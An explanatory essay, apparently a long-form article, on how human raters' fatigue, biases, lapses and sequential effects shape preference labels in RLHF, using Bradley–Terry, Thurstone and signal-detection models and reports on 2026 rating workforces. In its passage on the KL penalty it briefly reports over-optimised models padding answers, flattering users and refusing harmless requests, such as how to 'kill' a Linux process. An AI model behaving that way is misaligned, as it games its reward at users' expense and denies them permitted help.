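# Human raters as miscalibrated instruments in the training of AI from feedback

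## How do human judgments become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models using people's judgments of the models' answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers gather many thousands of these choices, fit a scoring model to them, and adjust the AI model until it tends to write answers that score well. Paul Christiano and colleagues used the approach on Atari games in 2017, and Daniel Ziegler, Christiano and others applied it to language models in 2019. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT established the method that led to ChatGPT.

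In a simple control problem, such as balancing a pole on a cart, a programmer can write the goal as a formula that gives one point for every step the pole stays upright. Nobody has a formula like that for a helpful answer or a good poem, but people can often tell which of two poems is better, even if they could write neither. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, says the method exists because it lets developers train for qualities they can recognise but cannot specify.

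The training signal starts with a rater's choices between pairs of answers, so the rater works as a measuring instrument. Unlike most instruments, a rater gets tired, has moods, and comes to each pair with the last one still in mind. Do these conditions change the rater's choices, and if so, does the change affect the finished model?

### One label's route into a model

Before rating starts, developers train the model on example answers so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 of these examples and then about 100,000 comparisons.

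In an example comparison from Lambert, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B mentions light interacting with the atmosphere and adds that it's basically just physics. The rater picks A, and the record of that choice is a preference label.

Many rating interfaces let raters show how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes five-point scales running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale, with no option for a tie, that Anthropic used in its early work. Developers usually reduce the rating to A or B before training on it, so a slight preference for A becomes the same label as a strong one. The label is also purely relative, so the preferred answer may only be the less wrong of two wrong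 answers.

Next the developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It is usually a language model itself, often a copy of the one already trained on example answers, as the RLHF Book, the textbook that goes with the course, explains. Scores and choices meet in a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, now known as the Bradley–Terry model:

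P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ converts their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. Since σ(2 − 1) is about 0.73, a rater has about a 73% chance of picking A under this formula. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%.

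Training uses the formula in reverse, starting with the recorded choices and searching for the scores that make them as probable as possible. Each label widens or narrows the gap between the two scores, and it pushes harder the less probable the formula made it. When the gap is 1, a label for A widens it with a force of 0.27 and a label for B narrows it with a force of 0.73. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, these pushes balance and the gap stays at 1. If 90 in 100 choose A, it grows to about 2.2. Raters' inconsistency therefore determines how far apart the scores end up. Few pairs receive a hundred labels, so the reward model has to pool judgments from many different pairs, each with perhaps one or two.

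The last stage is policy optimisation, where "policy" means the model being trained. The model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater reads these answers during training, so the reward model's score replaces the rater's judgment, on prompts the rater may never have seen.

Left alone, this process would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the quantity they maximise is

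average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities the model gives to possible answers have changed. The penalty is this distance multiplied by the constant β. Suppose a change to the model would raise the average reward by 0.5 at a distance of 4. The change is worth making if β is 0.1, because the penalty is 0.4, but not if β is 0.2, because the penalty is then 0.8.

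Lambert calls this penalty the main defence against over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising as the answers get worse. Typical symptoms are padding, flattery and refusals of harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a process on Linux. The penalty limits how much training can change the model, whether the change is good or bad.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular way to do this, trains the AI model directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so the points below about the formula's assumptions apply to it too.

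### What the formula takes for granted

The formula contains only a score for A and a score for B. It has no term for who judged, at what hour, or after which other items. It treats every label as a noisy reading of one stable preference, and whatever makes two labels differ as part of the noise.

Economists justify reducing preferences to one number with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It shows that if a person's preferences satisfy a few conditions, a single utility function can represent them. One condition is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If that person prefers C to A instead, no three scores can match their preferences. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the choice is framed,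 and combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into one verdict.

This criticism of the theory is fair, but a formula that is wrong in detail can still give useful scores if the departures from it are small or cancel out. We need to measure whether they do, and some vocabulary from measurement science helps with that.

### The rater as a kitchen scale

A kitchen scale might give readings of 997, 1,004, 1,001 and 998 grams for a bag of flour that weighs exactly 1,000 grams. This scatter is random error. It varies from one weighing to the next and tends to cancel out, so averaging repeated weighings reduces it.

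Suppose someone forgot to zero the scale with the bowl on it, so every reading is 30 grams too high. This is bias, a consistent error in one direction. If the true weight is 1,000 grams, a thousand weighings will give a very precise estimate of 1,030 grams. If the scale is accurate in the morning but reads higher as the kitchen warms, this is drift, a change over time in the reading for the same object. Someone who pools the whole day's readings can mistake drift for random error, and someone who weighs only in the afternoon can mistake it for bias.

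Random error, bias and drift all have counterparts in rating. A rater who wavers over two near-identical answers produces random error. Biases are well known in preference data, and Lambert lists several, including a preference for longer answers and an outsized influence of an answer's opening words. Drift would mean that a rater shown the same pair of answers picks one in the first hour and the other in the sixth.

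Reliability is the degree to which repeated readings agree, and validity is the degree to which they capture what one wanted to know. A rater who always picked the longer answer would be perfectly reliable but nearly useless as a judge of quality. Different raters can also agree because they share a bias, so high agreement is only partly reassuring.

A cook can calibrate a bad scale by putting a brass kilogram on it and adjusting the dial. Calibrating raters similarly means bringing their judgments into line with a known standard. Forecasters and machine-learning researchers use the word in another sense, for the match between confidence and accuracy. In that sense, a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. A rater could be well calibrated in one sense and poorly calibrated in the other.

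The comparison between raters and a scale is imperfect because a scale can be checked against a known weight, such as a brass kilogram, while raters often have no equivalent standard. Raters can be checked on arithmetic problems, which have known answers. But much preference data is closer to questions like "Which poem is better?", which have no known answer to check against.

### States, traits and honest disagreement

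A rater's choices depend partly on the rater state, which includes tiredness, mood and the lingering influence of recent items, and can change within hours. They also depend on lasting traits, such as culture, native language, professional training or a settled dislike of bullet points. Asking the same person again on another day can expose the effect of a state, but exposing the effect of a trait requires asking someone else, because the same person will reproduce it.

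Raters' traits also raise the question of what counts as an error. One rater may like a brisk answer to a worried question while another likes a gentle one, and neither has misread anything. For matters of taste, a workable test is to count a label as wrong if the same person would have chosen differently when rested and attentive. Under this test, a choice made while tired can be an error, but a difference in preference that comes from culture is not.

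The test fails on questions of fact. A layperson who prefers a fluent medical answer with the wrong dose in it is mistaken even when well rested, so a trait such as lack of expertise can also produce error.

The Bradley–Terry formula cannot distinguish careless labeling from real disagreement. A 73–27 split might come from 100 people who share one preference, some of whom were careless, or from 73 people who wanted one thing and 27 who wanted another. The fitted gap is 1 either way. Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal among the field's open questions. Developers should address careless labels with better working conditions or a statistical correction, but a real minority view requires them to decide whose preferences the model should serve.

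### Who rates AI answers in 2026

Professional workforces produce the preference data behind the most popular models, and brokers supply many of the workers. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 supply coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists to developers such as OpenAI and Meta. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or a little over $130 each. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, listed advertised rates of $24 to $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance.

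OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to internal documents obtained for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Project rules forbid the contractors to use AI for the task, and some have lost the work for doing so. One contractor who had trained models for various companies admitted to sometimes choosing at random. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reveals another OpenAI project, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies, partly to make the chatbot flatter users less. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Users also supply judgments when an app shows them two answers or a thumbs-up button, though companies may use those clicks only to compare models, not to train them.

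A buyer of labels writes detailed instructions and receives the data in batches. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract of about $500,000 runs for six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. The work can be far less orderly for the raters. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. One Sunday evening, Mercor offered her a project assessing chatbot conversations, with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed. An earlier project had disappeared within days, so she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Her story shows that some rating is done by tired people, but not how common such shifts are or whether her judgments got worse that night.

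Human comparisons are now one signal among several, and perhaps not the main one. AI judges, which are language models that pick the better answer in a rater's place, now supply much of the feedback, according to Lambert, and developers have moved more of their computing to automatic checks. These checks work where correctness can be tested, such as whether a program runs, a sum is right, or a reply is all in lower case as instructed. For work that can't be tested this way, such as advertising copy and financial analysis, 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars having professionals write rubrics that list what a good piece of work must contain. On Katya's first project, which was of this kind, hundreds of people spent several hours per task writing prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria, and other workers then reviewed the results. Rubrics reduce the influence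 of momentary impressions, but people still have to decide what goes into them.

The human share of the mix is not public for any current model. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Much of the evidence on how a rater's condition affects a label therefore has to come from laboratories and professions that have studied human judges for far longer.

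## What can go wrong inside a single comparison?

Psychologists have long asked people which of two things is heavier, brighter or better. Liang and Acuna (2019), in *Artificial mental phenomena*, date this field, psychophysics, to a book that Gustav Fechner published in 1860. In its standard task, the two-alternative forced choice, a person must pick one of two items even if they can't tell them apart. A rater who gives a preference label does the same task with a harder question. A wrong pick can have several causes, and psychophysicists have worked out how to distinguish them.

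### Measuring quality by inconsistency

A person who lifts weights of 100 and 102 grams will sometimes call the lighter one heavier, but will almost never do so with weights of 100 and 150 grams. The just noticeable difference is the smallest difference at which someone reaches a chosen level of accuracy, often 75%. People can still notice smaller differences some of the time, despite the name. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone traced the just noticeable difference to inconsistency. The same person judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and the more these judgments vary, the larger the just noticeable difference.

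This idea let Thurstone measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting, by counting how often judges preferred one sample to another. If 95% prefer A to B and only 60% prefer B to C, then A is presumably further above B than B is above C. Reward models depend on the same inference from preference rates to differences in quality.

In Thurstone's account, each look at a sample produces an impression of its quality. Impressions of the same sample vary around a typical value in a bell curve, and the judge picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. The chance of picking A is then

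P(A over B) = Φ((q_A − q_B) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B))

Here q_A and q_B are the typical values, s_A and s_B are the spreads of the impressions, and r is the correlation between the two impressions within one comparison. Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If both spreads are 1, r is 0, and A is one unit better, the judge picks A about 76% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model uses σ where Thurstone used Φ. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* (May and Solomon, 2013) shows why either can work. If a judge compares two noisy internal signals, the curve of correct choices follows the cumulative distribution of the noise, which is Φ for normal noise and σ for logistic noise. With suitable scaling, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so the choice between them hardly matters.

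A more important difference is that Thurstone gave every item its own spread, while Bradley–Terry gives each item only a score. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* works through an example with three handwriting samples. Judges mostly agree about A, less about B and least about C, so the spreads are 1, 1.5 and 2.25. B is 1 unit better than A, and C is 1.5 units better than B. Under Thurstone's law, 71% of judges prefer B to A and 71% prefer C to B, although the second gap is 50% larger. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to either pair would give the same gap, about 0.9.

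A reward model fitted this way will therefore tend to score hard-to-judge answers too close together. Thurstone thought it was safe to assume equal spreads for lifted weights, which all look alike, but doubted that the assumption held for English compositions. AI answers are much more like compositions, since raters may agree closely about a one-line fact and vary widely over a long legal argument.

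### Ability and leaning

Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell items apart from their readiness to give a particular response. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* has a toy example in which people judge 20 of 25 good sentences acceptable (80%) and 10 of 25 bad ones (40%). On the normal curve, these percentages correspond to 0.842 and −0.253. Their difference, 1.095, is the sensitivity, written d′. Minus half their sum, −0.29, is the criterion, which describes how acceptable a sentence must seem before people say yes. A negative value means they lean towards yes.

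A stricter judge accepts 60% of the good sentences and 20% of the bad ones. This judge's d′ is also 1.095, and both judges are right 70% of the time. They differ only in their criterion, which is +0.29 for the strict judge. Someone who looked only at acceptance rates might conclude that one of them was worse at the job.

A forced choice removes the bias towards answering "yes", but it can introduce a bias towards the first or second item. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* contrasts this position bias with the criterion bias of single-item judgments. In *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, a judge with a d′ of 1 and no position bias is right about 76% of the time wherever the correct item appears. If the judge favours one position, accuracy rises when the correct item is there and falls when it is in the other position, although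 the judge's ability to tell the items apart hasn't changed.

### One formula for four raters

A psychometric function is a curve that relates a person's choices to the size of the difference in front of them. For a rater who compares two answers, one version is

P(A) = ℓ/2 + (1 − ℓ)σ(kΔ + b)

- Δ is the true difference in quality, positive when A is better.
- k is the rater's sensitivity to that difference.
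- b is a pull towards A for some other reason, such as its position on the screen or its bullet points. A negative b is a pull towards B.
- ℓ is the lapse rate, the share of judgments made without attending to the answers. Half of those guesses land on A, which accounts for the ℓ/2.

With k at 1 and the other two at 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

A careful rater with k = 2, b = 0 and ℓ = 0.02 judges a pair in which A is better by one unit. Since σ(2) is 0.881, the rater picks A with probability 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.881 = 0.873. The table compares this rater with three others, each of whom differs from the careful one in a single respect.

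| Rater | Chance of picking A when Δ = 1 | When Δ = −1 | When Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.873 | 0.127 | 0.990 |
| Less sensitive (k = 1) | 0.726 | 0.274 | 0.972 |
| Pulled towards B (b = −1) | 0.726 | 0.056 | 0.989 |
| Inattentive (ℓ = 0.30) | 0.767 | 0.233 | 0.850 |

When Δ is 1, the less sensitive rater and the one with a pull towards B behave identically, so even a million labels on that pair wouldn't distinguish them. They differ on a pair in which B is better. The less sensitive rater then picks the worse answer 27% of the time and the other only 6%, because the pull now favours the right answer.

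The inattentive rater looks much like the less sensitive one on both of these pairs. An easy pair tells them apart, because a large enough difference between the answers makes up for low sensitivity but not for failing to read them. At Δ = 4, the less sensitive rater is wrong about 3% of the time and the inattentive one 15%.

The formula also gives the just noticeable difference, the Δ at which a rater is 75% accurate. Without lapses or a pull, it is about 1.1/k, so halving a rater's sensitivity k doubles it.

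Low sensitivity and lapses act as random error, so the better answer still wins most of the time. A pull is a bias, and it can make the worse answer usually win. With k = 2 and b = −1, A has to be half a unit better than B for the rater to pick each equally often, which psychophysicists call the point of subjective equivalence. If A is only a quarter of a unit better, the rater picks it 38% of the time.

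### Lapses on easy pairs

A few lapses can badly distort a model that ignores them. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, describe an observer who has completed 299 of 300 trials in a visual detection task, with a perfect score so far on the easiest stimulus. On the last trial, which is also easy, the observer blinks, guesses and gets it wrong. The slope of a curve fitted without a lapse rate then drops from 1.045 to 0.560, nearly halving the observer's apparent sensitivity. If the fit includes a small lapse rate, the slope is 1.062.

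A model without lapses gives an error on an easy item almost no probability, so fitting even one such error flattens the whole curve. The same thing happens with preference labels. Suppose the fitted gap between two answers is 4 and a rater picks the worse one. Under plain Bradley–Terry, the loss gradient that narrows the gap has a size of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. With a lapse rate of 0.10 in the formula, it is only 0.24.

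In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors compare video clips one or two seconds long, which usually took them three to five seconds. Their formula for the contractors' choices assumed a 10% chance of a random response, because they reasoned that people have some constant chance of error, however obvious the right choice. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) estimates this rate from data instead, and points out that the 2017 paper didn't explain where the 10% came from.

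For comparison, Wichmann and Hill capped their estimates at a level equivalent to ℓ = 0.12. They write that an observer who truly exceeds this level "requires extra encouragement, or possibly replacement". Their standard comes from simple visual tasks in a laboratory, so it probably won't apply unchanged to people who read long answers for hours.

A rater's errors on pairs that the experimenter considers easy can come from low sensitivity as well as from lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* therefore counts as lapses only the errors that remain however large the difference becomes. As the title suggests, some of these remaining errors may be deliberate tries of the other option rather than inattention.

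### Swapping the answers

Position bias is easy to detect by showing the same two answers in both orders. Suppose the careful rater develops a pull of 1 towards whichever answer comes first. They then pick A 94% of the time when it is first and 73% of the time when it is second. Without position bias, the two figures would be the same.

Many developers would randomise the order, which stops the bias from favouring either answer but doesn't restore the lost information. Averaged over both orders, the rater picks A 83.5% of the time instead of 87.3%, so the position bias now looks like slightly lower sensitivity.

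Swapping the order of the answers doesn't reveal a rater's preference for a feature. If the rater likes bullet points and B has them, they move with B, and the rater picks A 73% of the time in both orders. To detect this preference, raters have to compare two versions of the same answer, one with bullet points and one without. Someone must then decide whether the preference is an error. Bullet points may make an answer easier to read, in which case they belong in Δ, or they may only make it look organised.

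### Why severity cancels

Comparisons have one great advantage over scores. Suppose two answers deserve 7 and 6 out of 10, and a rater in a harsh mood takes two points off everything. The answers now seem to deserve 5 and 4, but A still wins by one point. If s is the rater's severity, then

Δ = (q_A − s) − (q_B − s) = q_A − q_B

and s disappears. It doesn't matter how harsh the rater is, or whether they were equally harsh yesterday, as long as both answers in the pair get the same treatment.

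With scores, the same harshness can reverse the result. If the harsh rater scores A and a neutral colleague scores B, A gets 5 and B gets 6. A single rater can cause the same reversal by scoring A in a harsh hour and B in a normal one. Thumbs-up buttons and rubric scores can have this problem because people judge each answer separately.

Thurstone noticed this effect in 1927. A judge who feels slightly more generous than usual sees more excellence in both handwriting samples, so the two impressions rise together and r is positive. In the earlier example, with spreads of 1 and a gap of 1, raising r from 0 to 0.5 raises the share of correct choices from 76% to 84%, because the variation that both samples share cancels out. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine sample makes its neighbour look worse, but he thought it was slight for handwriting.

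The cancellation works only for a uniform shift, as when a rater is harder to please overall. It doesn't work when mood or tiredness changes what the rater notices or cares about. If a bad mood makes someone harsher about jokes, and only B contains a joke, the mood biases them towards A. If tiredness makes all answers look much the same, it lowers k.

### What AI researchers call rationality

Researchers who study how machines can learn what people want write k as β, which is unrelated to the β in the penalty on policy optimisation. Their standard model of a person is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that the person is more likely to choose better options, and β sets how strongly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the model to many kinds of behaviour, including switching a robot off, and describes β as a measure of "how rational the human is". For a choice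 between two options, the paper's formula reduces to σ(β × the difference in reward), so β is the same as k. When β is 0 the person chooses at random, and as it grows they approach always picking the better option.

"Rationality" is an unfortunate name for k, because a rational rater may have a low k when the answers are hard to tell apart or the instructions are vague. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a more useful interpretation from earlier work, in which a person starts out indifferent between the options and has limited energy for finding out which is better. On this view, k depends on the rater's effort and could change during a shift.

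Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, develops a related idea mathematically. In the model, people balance the reward for choosing correctly against the difficulty of responding differently to nearly identical stimuli. The best balance is an S-shaped curve like the ones psychophysicists observe. A larger reward makes the curve steeper in the middle and brings it closer to 0 and 1 at the ends.

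To see how this would look in an experiment, Zhang simulated choices at four reward levels, the highest eight times the lowest, and fitted an ordinary psychometric function to them. From the lowest reward to the highest, sensitivity rose from 7.8 to 15.8, and the error rate at each end of the curve fell from 0.21 to 0.009, equivalent to a fall in ℓ from about 0.42 to 0.02. Because the choices were simulated, these results illustrate the theory but do not test it.

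If the theory is right, k and ℓ may often change together. In the mathematics, a higher reward has the same effect as a reduction in the effort that attention takes. Tiredness could plausibly increase that effort, which would both lower sensitivity and increase lapses, but only experiments with tired people can show whether it does. The theory also assumes that raters gain from being accurate. A rater on an hourly wage may not, unless someone checks the work.

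### Why ordinary labels don't reveal k

Preference labels alone are not enough to determine each rater's k, because the formula contains only the product kΔ. A quality gap of 1 judged with a sensitivity of 2 produces the same choices as a gap of 2 judged with a sensitivity of 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the Bradley–Terry model sets k to 1, and that estimating k requires a known reward.

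Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). They gave people a known goal, asked them to judge by it, and estimated k from their judgements before trying to learn an unknown goal. In their simulations, artificial people gave feedback on routes through a grid of coloured squares, with five responses for each of four practice goals. Using the estimated k worked better than assuming k was 1, especially when the feedback was poor.

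Overestimating k did more harm than underestimating it. A learner that assumes the judge is very sensitive treats every choice as strong evidence, so the judge's mistakes count heavily against the true goal. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when no good estimate is available. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering k for the particular comparisons where bias is likely.

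With the grid, the experimenters could tell people what to want, which most rating work doesn't allow. A developer could ask raters to pick the answer with fewer spelling mistakes, but that would measure their sensitivity to spelling mistakes, which might be quite different from their sensitivity to good advice.

### Is quality one thing?

All of these formulas need Δ to be a single number. Thurstone's first requirement was to specify a quality for the judges to compare, one that each sample could have more or less of. "Which answer is better?" barely meets it, since one answer can be more accurate but less clear than another.

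Suppose three answers rank A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for warmth. A rater who picks whichever answer wins on two of the three will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and could make the same choices every time. But if they judge each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, so its scores don't distinguish this consistent rater from one who picks at random.

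Most people probably don't judge answers using fixed weights. A rater who did, adding up weighted scores for accuracy, clarity and warmth, would never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. One number per answer would fully describe their preferences, even if the answers differed in many respects.

The weights may well differ between people. Thurstone warned that the bell curve might not describe a group split by prejudices for or against particular elements of a sample. The weights may also change within one person. A rater who has just caught an invented citation might care more about accuracy for the next few pairs. No fixed values of k, b and ℓ can describe that change, because its effect depends on which answer in each pair is more accurate.

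*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more broadly that human motivation doesn't reduce entirely to preferences or utility functions, and that random noise can't explain all the ways people fall short of their goals. This seems right about people's values in general, but it is less clear how much it matters when someone compares two explanations of why the sky is blue, where a single score might be a decent approximation.

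Developers could check whether a rater's preferences are circular by asking the rater to judge all three pairs among three answers. A circle occurs when the rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some circles will appear by chance, since a rater who tossed a coin for each pair would produce one in a quarter of such sets. If the same rater judges the same answers a week later and produces the same circle, chance becomes a less convincing explanation.

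## How does the previous item change the next judgment?

The formulas for a single comparison assume that earlier judgments have no effect. In a long shift, though, a rater has nearly always just judged something else, and this can affect the next judgment. Psychologists call this a sequential effect. It is called assimilation when the current judgment moves towards the previous one, so that a mediocre answer looks better after a good one, and contrast when the judgment moves away, so that the same answer looks worse.

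Assimilation could come from uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know what score to give may start from the last score and adjust it too little, or press the same key again. With contrast, an average response may seem worse after an excellent one, much as an ordinary room looks dark when you come in from the sun.

### The last rating and the last item

To separate the two effects, Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, had 25 students rate the attractiveness of 80 male faces twice each, on a scale from 1 to 8. Another group's average ratings served as each face's baseline. This let the researchers test how a rating depended on the previous face's baseline and, separately, on the score the student had just given that face.

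When students rated the attractiveness of faces, the previous rating and the previous face affected the next rating in opposite directions. A previous rating one standard deviation higher raised the next rating by 0.21 standard deviations, while a previous face one standard deviation more attractive lowered it by 0.11. When 28 other students rated ringtones, the increase was 0.17 and the decrease was 0.09.

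The previous face's two effects on the next rating nearly cancel. If the previous face was one point more attractive on the rating scale, the push away from it lowered the next rating by about 0.23 points. But that face would also have been rated about 1.1 points higher, and the pull towards its rating would have raised the next one by about 0.23 points. A study that measured only the previous face's attractiveness might therefore show no effect, even though a rating that was too high for its face would still raise the next one.

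Gradual drift could also explain the pull. If a student becomes more generous during the session, neighbouring ratings will resemble each other even if neither influences the other. Chang, Kim and Cho (2017), in *Sequential effects in preference decision*, avoided this problem by choosing which photograph came before each neutral one. Sixteen people rated 30 neutral art photographs twice, once after a photograph that an earlier group had liked and once after one it had disliked. They rated the neutral photographs 0.14 standard deviations higher after a liked one than after a disliked one. With faces and 16 new participants, the difference was 0.23. When another 16 people only had to say whether they preferred each photograph, they said yes to 51% of the neutral ones after a liked photograph and 49% after a disliked one.

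In a final experiment, 24 people watched the first photograph for a red dot instead of rating it. They still rated the neutral photograph 0.15 standard deviations higher after a liked one, although this result only just reached statistical significance. It is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' account, in which the previous rating draws the next one toward it and the previous item only pushes the next rating away.

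Huang and colleagues also alternated faces with ringtones. A ringtone's quality had no measurable effect on the rating of the next face, but that rating still shifted slightly toward the number the student had given the ringtone (an effect of 0.07). Contrast may therefore require items of the same kind, while the tendency to give a number close to the last one can carry over between kinds.

### How the whole set shifts a rating

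Raters also compare an item with everything else they have seen recently. According to adaptation-level theory, which *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* (2018) describes, people judge an item by its distance from the average of its context. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a richer account in 1965, range-frequency theory, in which two things matter: where the item lies between the worst and the best, and how many items it beats. Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, write it as

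J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R = (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

F = (i − 1) / (N − 1)

S is the item's actual value, i is its rank counting up from the worst, and N is the number of items. The weight w sets how much the range matters compared with the rank.

Suppose a rater sees five answers with true qualities of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100. The answer worth 60 lies halfway along the range, so R is 0.5, and it beats three of the other four, so F is 0.75. With w at 0.5, J is 0.625, which gives a rating of 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 7. In a stronger set of 20, 60, 80, 90 and 100, the same answer is still halfway along the range but beats only one other answer, so F falls to 0.25. J drops to 0.375 and the rating to 3.25.

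One outstanding answer can also lower another answer's rating. If the best answer in the first set were worth 180 instead of 100, the answer worth 60 would keep its rank but be only a quarter of the way up the range, and its rating would drop from 4.75 to 4.

Tripp and Brown tested range-frequency theory on 40 students, who each drew 69 payments in credits and rated their satisfaction with every one. For half the students, most payments were near the top of the range, and for the other half, most were near the bottom. The average payment was 14 credits in both groups, so the groups would have been equally satisfied if students had only compared each payment with the average. The students who mostly drew high payments were more satisfied, with a mean rating of 4.49 out of 7 against 3.77 for the others. Of the 37 students in the analysis, the theory fitted 21 best, while eight seemed to use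 only the range and eight only the rank.

### Why the direction differs between studies

The previous item's effect seems to depend partly on how similar the two items are. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, had about 50 people per experiment rate 75 images and then rate them again in a different order. The images ranged from varied photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes to ellipses, which people rated for how squashed they looked. The table shows how much the second rating changed, in points on a seven-point scale, for each extra point in the column's quantity.

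| Images | Previous image's latest rating | Previous image's first rating | Same image's first rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied photographs | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.86 |
| Sunsets | 0.12 | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.59 |
| One model in a photoshoot | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.45 |
| Ellipses | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0.28 |

Pombo and colleagues conclude that sequential effects grow as items become more alike. A related possibility is that people were less sure how to rate the ellipses than the varied photographs, and so relied more on their previous rating. As the last column shows, their first ratings predicted their second ratings much less well for the ellipses. The experiments don't separate the effects of similarity and uncertainty. Either way, the previous rating probably affects a rater less when they move from a poem to a tax question than when they judge fifty versions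 of the same poem.

Judges may also differ in what they look for. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, analysed 3,872 scores from the 2012 and 2016 Games, expecting the assimilation that earlier researchers had found in Olympic gymnastics. Within rounds, however, the correlation between neighbouring scores was negative in six of the eight events, from −0.19 to −0.36, and about zero in the other two. Across all rounds the correlation was positive, but later rounds have harder dives and lower scores, which is enough to make neighbouring scores alike.

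Kramer suggests that judging synchronisation makes people look for differences, which would produce contrast, whereas gymnastics judges notice similarities. But the evidence for contrast is weaker than it looks. Each round has only eight dives, and in a random sequence of eight scores, the correlation between neighbours averages about −0.14 even if no score influences another, because the scores that remain after a high one are lower on average. The pairs also dived in the same order in every round, so if a strong pair happened to dive just before a weak one, all 11 judges saw the same drop five or six times.

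The effect of the previous item also depends on the form of the answer. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) examines labels that online workers gave to text for machine learning. In one task, workers decided which of two events happened first. Their odds of choosing a label were about 40% lower if they had just chosen it than if they had just chosen the other, even after controlling for the correct answer. This could be due to contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely.

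Workers who scored translations on a 100-point slider instead stayed close to their last score. The pull of the previous score was only 0.03 for good workers but 0.19 for those who had failed the quality checks. For the good workers, it shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the scale. Preference labels are also a choice between two options, so a rater who has picked A four times in a row might feel that B is due. However, neither of these tasks involved comparing AI answers.

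### When the previous item is information

Sometimes a rater should take the previous item into account. For *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues cut recordings of 28 people talking about their lives into 2,574 clips. Online workers rated how positive and how excited each speaker sounded. Some heard a speaker's clips in their original order, while others heard clips from different speakers and recordings shuffled together.

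The average ratings hardly differed (for positivity, 5.37 in the original order and 5.26 in random order). But the workers who heard the clips in the original order came 0.06 to 0.15 points closer to the speakers' own ratings of their emotions. They also agreed slightly less with one another, so in this case higher agreement went with lower accuracy.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the speakers rated themselves only once per topic, after about ten clips' worth of talking. If hearing clips in order just makes the ratings more alike, they could move closer to that single rating without being more accurate about any one clip. Still, an angry reply can be hard to recognise without the remark that provoked it. A developer who wants ratings of individual turns in a chatbot conversation would probably do better to shuffle whole conversations than the turns within them.

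### The virtual dog and the moving reference point

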